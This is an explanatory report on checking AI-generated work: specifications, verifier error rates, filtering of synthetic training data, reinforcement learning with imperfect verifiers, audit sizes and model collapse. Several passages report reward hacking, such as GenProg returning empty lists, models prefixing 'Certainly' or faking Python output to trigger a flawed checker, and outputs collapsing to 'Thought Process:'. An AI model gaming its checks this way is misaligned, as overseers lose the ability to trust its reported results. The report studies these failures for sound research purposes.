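# Checking AI-generated work: synthetic data, engineering outputs and the division of engineering into checkable subtasks

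## What does it mean to verify something an AI has produced?

In engineering, verifying a product means establishing that it meets the conditions someone has set for it. Engineers verified bridges, aircraft parts and computer programs long before AI could produce them. Verification matters more now because AI systems write code, mathematical proofs, engineering designs and training examples for other AI systems faster than people can read them. Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization* that code from a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) tends to look right, run, and pass a few tests whether or not it does what the user wanted, so its errors are harder to spot than those in handwritten code.

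The generator is the AI system that produces the output. The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects that output, which may be a set of tests, a program that checks proofs, a simulation, a second AI model or a person. The verifier does not need information about the generator. Tan (2026) observes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a deterministic checker can decide whether an object has an exactly stated property regardless of how the object was produced. People can therefore use the work of a system they do not trust, provided they have good reason to trust the check.

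In software the generator is often an AI agent, a language model that repeatedly reads files, edits them, runs commands and responds to the results until it has finished the task. The first check on its code is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that each run one piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code, which a reviewer examines before anyone merges it.

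### From a request to a check

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers. That request is the requirement: what the output must achieve, usually in ordinary language. A test program needs something more exact. It needs a specification, a version of the requirement, or of part of it, precise enough to check against. A specification for sorting can have two clauses, which must hold for every possible input list:

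- each number in the output is at least as large as the number before it;
- each value occurs in the output exactly as often as it occurs in the input.

The verifier then checks the function against the specification. It might run the function on ten lists and inspect the results, or it might be a proof checker, which can cover all lists at once. Either step, from requirement to specification or from specification to verifier, can go wrong even when the other is correct.

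A verifier is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification. Ten unit tests are not sound for the specification above, because they check only ten of the lists it covers. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a widely used collection of programming exercises. The exercise called for the elements that two lists share, without repeats and in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted the shared elements but then, in its last line, converted them to a set, a data structure that does not preserve order. The function passed the exercise's own tests because the numbers happened to come out sorted, but it failed when Liu and colleagues supplied [6, 8, 1] as both lists. At the time, popular collections of this kind averaged fewer than ten tests per exercise.

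Fidelity is how well the specification captures the requirement. Without its second clause, the sorting specification would require only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, and a mathematical proof would confirm this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a very similar case at MIT Lincoln Labs, where researchers were evaluating GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by making random changes and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Their tests for a broken sorting program measured only whether the output was in order, and GenProg altered the program so that it always returned an empty list.

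The two failures call for different remedies. Testing ChatGPT's function on more inputs would have exposed its error, as one extra input did. GenProg's empty list would have passed on any number of inputs, since an empty list always counts as being in order, and only a better specification would have caught it.

It is also harder to know when a specification is good enough. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a function that keeps one copy of each number returns [1, 2, 3, 4], and a function that discards every repeated number returns [1, 3, 4]. Both readings are reasonable, and only the user can say which was meant. Expert review does not reliably catch a weak specification either. Lahiri describes one, written by the language model GPT-4, for finding the common elements of two lists. It required everything in the result to appear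 in both inputs, and nothing to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it did not require the result to contain the common elements, so an empty list satisfied it. An automated method found the omission by replacing correct outputs with altered ones and measuring how often the specification rejected them.

In regulated engineering, the requirement may be a paragraph of law or a design brief. Tan lists ways a specification can depart from it: the text is ambiguous, somebody omits an unstated convention (such as the load level at which a limit applies) or miscopies a threshold, or the specification covers less than people assume. An organisation can approve a specification, and usually must, but Tan insists that approval is a recorded decision, not proof that the specification matches the requirement. Even the two-clause sorting specification omits how long the function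 may take and whether it may alter the original list. These omissions hardly matter for ten numbers, but the time limit may be most of what the user cares about when sorting ten billion.

The vocabulary in this field is not settled. Lahiri, for instance, uses "soundness" to mean that a specification does not rule out valid programs.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance occurs when a verifier passes an output that fails the requirement, and a false rejection occurs when it refuses one that meets the requirement. Tan separates false acceptances into outputs that break the specification, which a sound verifier never accepts, and outputs that meet the specification but not the requirement, which a sound verifier can still accept.

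A verifier can be sound and still reject correct work. A test that expects the text "3" and refuses "3.0" rejects correct sorting functions without accepting any incorrect ones. Tan treats these false rejections as a loss of efficiency, not of assurance, which seems right as long as retrying is practical, but a verifier that rejected everything would be useless despite being sound.

Many verifiers used in practice reject some correct outputs and pass some wrong ones, and people often miscalculate the quality of the outputs that pass. Suppose a verifier passes 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows the results when it checks 100 outputs from each of two generators.

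| | Generator right 60% of the time | Generator right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 57 | 19 |
| Wrong, accepted (false acceptance) | 8 | 16 |
| Correct, rejected (false rejection) | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong, rejected | 32 | 64 |
| Wrong share of everything accepted | 8 of 65, about 12% | 16 of 35, about 46% |

The verifier and its error rates are the same in both columns, but an output that passes the check has a one-in-eight chance of being wrong in the first and about a one-in-two chance in the second. In general, if a share p of the outputs is correct, and the verifier passes a share t of correct outputs and a share f of wrong ones, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f).

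*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) uses a form that is easier to remember, which multiplies the generator's odds of correct to wrong output by t/f, here 95/20, or 4.75. Odds of 60 to 40 (1.5) become about 7.1, and odds of 20 to 80 (0.25) become about 1.2. One pass through the verifier multiplies both generators' odds by the same factor, but the weaker generator's odds start too low for that factor to make its output reliable.

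The share of outputs that pass does not directly measure the generator's accuracy either. In the table, 65% and 35% of outputs pass, but 60% and 20% are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw pass rate of an imperfect verifier generally overstates the accuracy of weak generators and understates that of strong ones. For the verifier in the table, the pass rate is too high when fewer than 80% of outputs are correct and too low when more than 80% are. If the shares of correct outputs (t) and wrong outputs (f) that the verifier passes are known, the true accuracy is the pass rate minus f, divided by t − f. For the weaker generator this gives (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), which is the true 20%. In practice, t and f have to be estimated from outputs that people have already labelled right or wrong. For a verifier that passes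 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, with a raw pass rate of 30%, the paper estimates that about 200 labelled examples are needed to narrow the confidence interval to a width of 0.1.

The false-acceptance rate, f, depends on which model produced the work as well as on the verifier, though the discussion so far has treated it as a fixed property of the verifier. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's answers to problems with known solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The weak model's mistakes were often easy to spot, for example because it contradicted itself. The strong model would make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the result read like a correct solution.

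A better generator may thus gain less from a check than the check's record suggests. For example, suppose the weak generator is right 60% of the time and the strong one 80%. If we put those two rates into the formula and keep t at 95%, about 18% of what the verifier accepts is wrong in both cases. The strong generator makes fewer errors, but the verifier misses a larger share of them. Newer models will have different numbers, but Han's practical rule doesn't depend on them. A verifier's false-acceptance rate has to be measured on the mistakes of the generator it will be checking. A rate measured on errors that were planted or taken from elsewhere can be far lower than the one that applies.

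### Verification asymmetry

Checking is worth the trouble mainly where it costs less than doing the work again. Verification asymmetry is the property of tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, takes Sudoku as an example. To solve a hard puzzle, a person may have to try many candidate digits and backtrack. To check a finished grid, it is enough to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the digits printed in the original puzzle are still in place. (Forget that last condition and any valid grid from any other puzzle will pass, which is a failure of fidelity again.)

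Adding two 900-digit numbers has no such asymmetry, because checking a proposed sum more or less requires doing the addition. Wei also notes that people can create an asymmetry by preparing in advance. With an answer key, checking the sum only takes a comparison, and a thorough set of test cases makes it similarly easy to check code that would be tedious to read. Someone still has to do the preparation, which saves work if many outputs will go through the same check but may save none for a single output.

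A check can be valid whether or not the task is asymmetric. Tan treats asymmetry as a question of whether an AI generator is worth using. If the verifier merely repeats the computation that produces the answer, one might as well use the verifier alone. There is dispute over how much of engineering resembles the Sudoku and how much resembles the long addition.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In UC Irvine course slides that draw on a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, the question for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "Am I building the right product?" According to NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows that a product complies with each of its approved "shall" statements, and validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in the intended environment.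 Validation tests therefore use realistic conditions to establish whether typical users can do their work with the product.

As defined above, verification compares the output with the specification. Validation compares it with what people need, so it can reveal a specification that misstates the request or one that faithfully captures a mistaken request. Imagine that a clinic asks for a program that sorts patients by waiting time, longest first. The program may meet its specification for every possible list, and the specification may match the request exactly. But if the staff wanted the list so they could see the most urgent patients first, the clinic asked for the wrong thing. Testing against the specification won't reveal that mistake, but watching a nurse use the list for a morning might. NASA advises projects to keep asking whether they are building the right product from the earliest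 design phases, when they can still change direction at reasonable cost.

The methods for the two activities overlap, and NASA's handbook lists four. Analysis uses calculation and simulation, often because the product does not exist yet. Inspection is visual examination, such as checking that a safety pin carries a red flag with the required words on it. Demonstration shows the product in use, as when a pilot sits in a mock-up cockpit and reaches for every control. Testing gathers detailed measurements under controlled conditions and uses the most resources. No formula determines which method to use, and the handbook leaves the choice to engineering judgement.

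## How is synthetic training data checked before a model learns from it?

Synthetic data is training examples written by a model rather than collected from people or the world. Developers use it where human examples are scarce or expensive, as with competition-level programming problems or records of an agent completing an office task. A model can write hundreds of thousands of examples, but many will be wrong, badly posed or near-copies of one another, so developers filter them before training.

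### From prompt to training set

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, describe a training set for competitive programming in which models wrote every task, solution and test. They built it in these steps:

1. Models extracted features such as "binary search" from 10,000 existing programming problems, expanded the list, and combined compatible features into new tasks.
2. For each task, a model wrote a range of test inputs, including extreme ones. Nobody yet knew the correct outputs.
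3. Reasoning models wrote eight candidate solutions per task.
4. The pipeline ran every candidate on every input and took the most common output as the correct one. On problems with known answers, a vote among eight solutions was right 94.7% of the time.
5. The pipeline scored the candidates on half of the tests and kept the best one if it also did well on the other half.
6. GPT-5 attempted the tasks, and the developers discarded the 36.9% on which it never passed, on the assumption that those tasks were ambiguous or underspecified.
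7. People audited 150 randomly chosen tasks. They found 90.0% of them well defined, and judged 87.3% of the chosen solutions and 87.3% of the voted test outputs correct.

About one solution in eight was therefore still wrong, though another automatic filter followed the audit. Even so, a model trained on 64,000 solutions chosen this way scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, compared with 47.0% for a model trained on 64,000 unchecked solutions. For 200,000 tasks, the check took 1.6 million candidate solutions and 24 million program runs, or 120 runs per task.

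Filtering discards a lot of data. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) gives the counts after each stage for a set of programming problems with machine-written tests. The last column here is calculated from those counts.

| Stage | Problems left | Discarded at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 11,468 | not given |
| Filter by type of solution | 6,706 | 41.5% |
| Run the solutions | 3,928 | 41.4% |
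| Filter with generated tests | 3,061 | 22.1% |
| Keep problems with both correctness and speed tests | 2,978 | 2.7% |

Other pipelines keep even less. *SciWalker* (2026), which generates scientific programming problems, started with 66,889 candidates and filtered them in stages to 32.2%, then 25.7%, and finally 12.2%, or 8,178 problems. *KARL* (2026), which trains an agent to search documents, generated 13,882 questions for one training set, discarded almost 40% as duplicates and ended with 1,218, or 8.8%. *Agent-R²* (2026) kept about 4,000 of 10,000 starting documents. It lost about 2,200 when selecting documents that describe a workflow, and about 3,800 more when finding and verifying suitable attachments. A low yield is poor evidence of clean data, because the generator may have been weak or the filters may have rejected a lot of good work.

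Developers remove duplicates so that a few examples do not dominate training, and they remove benchmark questions so that the trained model cannot score well from memory. Matching text is the way to do either that takes the least computation. *SPARK* (2026) discards any record that shares a 13-gram, a run of 13 consecutive words or word pieces, with a test set. Text matching of this kind misses reworded questions, so *SAND-Math* (2025) uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, to find the five benchmark questions nearest to each new one. A language model then decides whether any of the five is the same question. That check removed only 4 questions, while a separate search for near-duplicates removed 1,293 (7.3%). Pools assembled from published datasets can be far more repetitive. In *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), removing duplicates and benchmark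 questions eliminated 62% of a pool of mathematics problems.

### What each filter lets through

Matching a known answer takes almost no computation per item once someone has supplied an answer key. A program extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. It rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a right one in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" for "1/2". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that in mathematics at least 99% of the answers such rules accept are correct, but that the rules reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Results also depend heavily on the settings, with four configurations of widely used checkers accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

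The answer key itself can be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of English questions that people had paired with database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62%).

This filter also passes correct answers reached by wrong reasoning, since it checks only the final answer. A model that simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. A model that trains on the first solution learns the method along with the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose tasks call for a general rule but whose checker tests only the labels given to individual cases. One trained model listed labels case by case, without finding a rule, on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Some developers use process reward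 models, which grade each step of a solution, but these grades depend on style as well as logic. When researchers trained a model against one, 43% of the model's gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased its solutions.

For code, the usual filter runs the program against tests in an isolated environment. This takes more computing than comparing answers and tends to make the opposite error, because short test suites pass some faulty programs, as HumanEval's did. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with three tests each. The tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these were wrong, so the longer suite had also rejected correct programs.

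Synthetic tests can also miss errors when the same model writes both the tests and the code. *SciWalker* uses a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write each problem, two implementations and the tests, to repair whatever fails, and to review the quality of the result. If the model gets a physical formula wrong by a factor of two, it may put the mistake into both the code and the expected values, and every test will pass. As a safeguard, one implementation uses basic numerical functions, the other calls established scientific libraries, and the pipeline compares their outputs. This exposes coding mistakes but not a misunderstanding that went into both versions. The repair step can also hide a fault, because when a test fails, the model may revise the problem, the code or the test, and any change that makes them agree is accepted. Using several models helps, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge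 that errors the models share can survive a vote.

Data checked this way can still be useful. Training Qwen3.5-9B on *SciWalker*'s problems raised its score on SciCode, a benchmark curated by scientists, from 29.3% to 39.2%. The developers chose which version of the model to report by its SciCode score, which inflates the 39.2% figure, but the same version also gained 17.3 points on DS-1000, a benchmark they did not use to choose it.

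When there is no answer key and nothing to run, developers use a model judge, a language model asked to grade or criticise an output. Each verdict requires a model call. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a judge examined 4,413 records of agents following written procedures and rejected 1,542. The most common reason, in 895 records, was an incorrect or incomplete deliverable. In 431 records, the agent had not genuinely carried out the procedure. A second judge agreed with the first on 91 of 100 sampled records. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, but the verdicts could still be wrong, since two models can make the same mistake.

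Language models used as judges usually accept too many bad answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Some judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

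Other judges are too strict, especially with hard problems. *FLAMES* (2025) tested a filter designed to discard unsolvable synthetic problems on the real problems in MATH-500. The filter rejected 30% of them, including 14% of the easiest and 49% of the hardest. Wu and colleagues discarded every task that GPT-5 failed, which may also have removed tasks that were valid but difficult. A judge may also measure the wrong thing. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), a general quality score passed only 14% to 45% of the responses that were faithful to their source.

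Human inspection costs the most per item. To repair BIRD, one member of Zhu and Kang's team corrected each example, a second verified the correction, and another settled disagreements. Few projects can afford this for a whole dataset, so people mostly check a sample to estimate what the automatic filters missed. For *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), four doctoral students checked 100 coding tasks and found 94 valid. Human reviewers also miss errors, and it was people who produced the faulty labels in BIRD.

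### When the check becomes the reward

The filters above act once, before training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the check runs throughout training and its verdicts are what the model learns from. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less so. In a widely used method called GRPO, the strength of the push on answer i is its advantage:

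A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *KARL* removed both kinds of question, those its model answered correctly in all 16 attempts and those it never got right. The formula gives a wrong answer the same advantage as a correct one if the verifier accepts both.

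Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the verifier errs at random. The outcome depends on J = t − f, the share of correct answers that the verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. When J is positive the model improves, though more slowly as J shrinks. When J is zero the model drifts, and when J is negative it gets steadily worse. Training runs on Python problems with artificial noise switched from improvement to decline at zero, as predicted. The example verifier from earlier, with t at 95% and f at 20%, has a J of 0.75, so in theory its errors only delay learning, but real training stops at some point. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, the model in these experiments scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, against 20.8 without noise.

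*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports small losses on MBPP when the test results for whole groups of answers were inverted. With 20% of groups inverted, the final score stayed within about one point of the clean run, and with 30% within about two, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Inverting a group reverses every advantage in it, so when a fraction p of groups is inverted, the average training update is (1 − 2p) times its noise-free value, or 60% of it when p is 20%. Flipping 10% of individual test results did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.854. When language models predicted the test results instead, a verifier with 30 billion parameters led to a score of 0.871, and one with 4 billion led to 0.704.

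Practical verifiers tend to make the same mistake repeatedly, and the model being trained can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an otherwise perfect checker with one deliberate fault at a time. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and continued with mostly correct arithmetic. Every answer then earned the reward, so progress stopped early. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote imitation Python code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

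The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict how well training went. When the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct sum, training plateaued. Halving the accepted range to one side of the correct sum reduced the initial errors but gave a worse result, apparently because the model learned to overshoot or undershoot. False rejections were much less harmful. In one test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

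Verifiers that nobody has sabotaged can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the model judge was susceptible to stock openings, and 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another case they cite, incomplete MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, because the model did not learn to exploit the gaps. Both cases fit their conclusion that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error.

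Zhu and Kang tested the effect of wrong answer keys by training a model on reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes. Accuracy ended 8 to 10 points lower than with clean data when all the answers were wrong, and 1.5 points lower when 10% were wrong. Earlier work had reported much smaller losses from supposedly all-wrong data, but at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in that data were right.

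It is unclear how far these figures carry over to other models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and some Qwen results are hard to interpret. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the benchmark's problems leaked into the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

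### How large an audit needs to be

A clean sample proves more the larger it is. If a share e of the dataset is wrong and an auditor draws k items independently, the chance that all of them are correct is (1 − e)^k. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for e gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

Zhu and Kang found no errors in a final sample of 100 verdicts from their model judge, so they report an upper bound of 3% on its error rate. Lowering the bound to 1% would require checking 299 items without finding an error, and 0.1% would require 2,995. At five minutes an item, those checks would take about 25 and 250 hours. These sample sizes apply to a dataset of any size, but a larger dataset can contain more errors within the same bound. With 200,000 examples, a 1% bound allows up to 2,000 wrong ones.

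These numbers apply only if the auditor finds no errors. If the sample contains one error, a 1% upper bound on the error rate requires 473 items. Audits of real datasets often find several errors. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reports 6 invalid tasks out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 12%. Wu and colleagues found wrong solutions in 12.7% of 150 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 19%.

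The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who misses half of them can claim a bound of about 2% at best from 299 apparently clean items. If an audit leads to changes in the pipeline, the next audit needs new items. Zhu and Kang revised their judge's instructions after finding errors and then drew another sample. But repeating the process until a sample comes out clean weakens the guarantee, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

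### Faults that no single example shows

A dataset can pass all of these checks and still be nearly useless because its examples are too alike. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes datasets deliberately made narrow, starting from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with about 7,400 for training. For the narrowest dataset, the researchers took the first 0.1% of those problems, about seven, and had a model write 999 variants of each. This produced about 7,000 problems, nearly as many as in the original. If each is well posed and correctly solved, an audit of 2,995 items would find nothing wrong.

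Removing duplicates helps only if the method recognises reworded copies. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) compared 159.6 million synthetic documents by their 60-grams and found 1,729 near-duplicates, which it cited as confirmation that the content was highly diverse. The count is weak evidence of variety, because two documents can say the same thing in different words without sharing a 60-gram.

The variety of tasks in a dataset affects training. Wu and colleagues compared two datasets of 200,000 solutions each. The model trained on eight solutions to each of 25,000 tasks scored 52.5% on LiveCodeBench, while the model trained on one solution to each of 200,000 tasks scored 60.3%.

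A filter also can't detect that some kinds of examples are missing. When Wu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of 1,000 of their tasks, 90% fell into two adjacent levels near the hard end of the scale, and none fell into the three easiest. They think this probably limited the gains on easy problems, although nothing was wrong with the tasks. To find such a gap, someone has to specify what the whole collection should contain, for example by topic and difficulty, and then count the examples of each kind.

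Filtering can also create gaps in the training data. The hardest problems make up 27% of MATH-500, but only 19% of what remained after the solvability filter in *FLAMES*. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) proves for a simple statistical model that a stricter filter can produce a worse model even when it measures errors perfectly, partly because of such changes in the data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model repeatedly retrained on filtered output drifts towards whatever the verifier treats as correct.

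## What happens to a model trained on data that an imperfect checker has passed?

A model trained on synthetic data can write the training data for its successor, and so on for many generations. Early studies of this loop did no filtering. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They had this model write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this decline model collapse, in which rare material disappears first and later generations drift further from the original text.

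Chance alone can remove rare material. Suppose 1% of the documents in a collection are about a rare disease, and a model trained on them reproduces the mix of topics perfectly. If it writes 100 documents to train the next model, the probability that none of them is about the disease is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, the next model has no examples of the topic and cannot bring it back. A larger dataset makes each loss less likely, but the losses are permanent, so they add up over generations.

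Real data can restore what models lose when they are trained repeatedly on synthetic data. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that errors grow exponentially across generations unless training includes enough real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Technohybridism* (2026), report that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it. Other analyses, cited in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

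### Why filtering changes the outcome

A model's output can contain better answers than the model can pick out. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Standard software can compute these exactly, so the answers are easy to check. When the model gave one answer per matrix, 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the correct values. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%. A checker that picks out the good candidates therefore adds information that the model lacks.

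Feng and colleagues also worked out how good the checker has to be in a simple case. Every item has one of two labels, a generator assigns the labels with some errors, a verifier discards some of the items, and a linear classifier learns from the rest. As before, t is the share of correct labels that the verifier passes and f is the share of wrong ones. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the best possible rule if the generator's error rate is below

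p* = 1 / (1 + f/t)

and learns the exact opposite if the error rate is above it. The condition is equivalent to requiring that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted items.

For the example verifier from earlier, with t at 95% and f at 20%, p* is about 0.83. The weaker generator in that example was wrong 80% of the time, just below this limit. Almost half of what the verifier accepts from it is wrong, but with unlimited data the classifier still learns the right rule, because most of the accepted labels are correct. If the generator were wrong 90% of the time, most of the accepted labels would be wrong, and the classifier would learn those instead. This condition is stricter than the one Rad and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, where t only has to exceed f.

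The switch is less abrupt with real datasets, which are finite. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations with a weak verifier, a classifier trained on about 10,000 accepted examples did better than one trained on more.

They tested the theory on the eigenvalue task, with a generator that had learned from 200,000 matrices. A new model trained on 10 million of the generator's unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, despite having 50 times as much data. When a perfect checker filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. They then let the checker pass some wrong answers at random. The new model overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to passing every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones.

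By the two-label formula, the checker would have needed to be much better, passing no more than about 25% of wrong answers, because the generator was wrong on about 80% of matrices. The formula may have overstated the requirement here because a wrong eigenvalue can still be close to the right one, whereas with only two labels a wrong label is always the opposite of the right one.

### When the checker has a bias of its own

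Feng and colleagues' theory treats each acceptance as an independent random event. Many real checkers err consistently in one direction, and Yi and colleagues analyse what such a checker does over repeated rounds of retraining. Their data follow a linear model:

y = x·θ* + ξ

Here x is a list of inputs, θ* is the list of true coefficients, which the model has to estimate, and ξ is random noise with standard deviation σ. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, θc, and a radius r around it within which the true coefficients lie. It accepts an example (x, y) if

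|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

The left side is the gap between y and the verifier's prediction. On the right, r‖x‖ allows for the verifier's uncertainty about the coefficients, which matters more for larger inputs, and σc allows for ordinary noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θc and θ*. Its selectivity depends on the radius r, since a smaller r leads to more rejections.

The first model learns from real data. In each later round, the current model generates values of y for new inputs, the verifier filters them, and a new model learns only from the accepted examples. Suppose the current model's predictions are lower than the verifier's. Noise scatters the generated values around the model's predictions, and the verifier rejects more of the low values than of the high ones. The average accepted value is therefore higher than the model's prediction, so the next model's predictions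 are closer to the verifier's. Without a filter, nothing moves the predictions toward the verifier's, and random errors from each round accumulate.

This pull can improve a model that learned from few real examples. Such a model has a large random error, or variance, and moving it towards a fixed point reduces that variance. The cost is that the fixed point may be in the wrong place. For the simplest case, estimating a single average, Yi and colleagues show that the mean squared error after one round is approximately

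σ² × [m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀]

compared with σ²/n₀ before it. In this formula:

- n₀ is the number of real examples and n₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones;
- m₂ is the fraction of the noise variance that remains after filtering, which is always below 1;
- m₁ is how far, in units of σ, the filter would shift the average if the model were already right;
- m₃ measures how lopsided the filtered noise is.

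If the verifier is centred on the truth, m₁ and m₃ are both zero. For example, if such a verifier accepts values within 1.4σ of its centre, m₂ is 0.5, and one round with plenty of synthetic data cuts the mean squared error to a quarter of its original value. With a biased verifier, the m₁² term remains however much data the model generates.

Yi and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, the model's expected squared distance from the verifier's estimate, θc, shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise vanishes too, so the model converges to θc and inherits any bias in it. A more selective verifier speeds up this convergence, but the model still converges to θc.

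In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the true value is 1.0, the verifier's centre is 1.2, and the model starts at 0.7. Each round halves the model's distance to the verifier's centre.

| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.075 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1.1375 | 0.14 |
| Limit | 1.20 | 0.20 |

The first round removes most of the error, and the second moves the model past the truth. The model still ends up closer to the truth than it began. A model that started at 0.9 would end up further away, with its error falling from 0.10 to 0.05, then rising to 0.125 and eventually to 0.20. In the long run, this kind of retraining helps only if the verifier is closer to the truth than the model was at the start.

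As the model approaches the verifier's centre, a growing share of its output passes, even in rounds where its real error is rising, so developers cannot detect the reversal from the pass rate. To know when to stop, they need evidence that does not come from the verifier, such as real examples kept out of training.

If a check sets only an upper limit, the model has no central value to converge to. Each round removes the highest values, which lowers the average, so the next model generates lower values still. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate keeps reaching new lows without bound, even though a reasonable value would pass the check at every stage.

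They also tested their predictions on MNIST images of handwritten digits. The generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and produce new ones, and it started with only 500 real images. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic and retrained the generator on them.

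FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. The best retrained generator reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images got much worse. With weaker verifiers, which had been trained on fewer real images, the generators stopped improving early or began to get worse.

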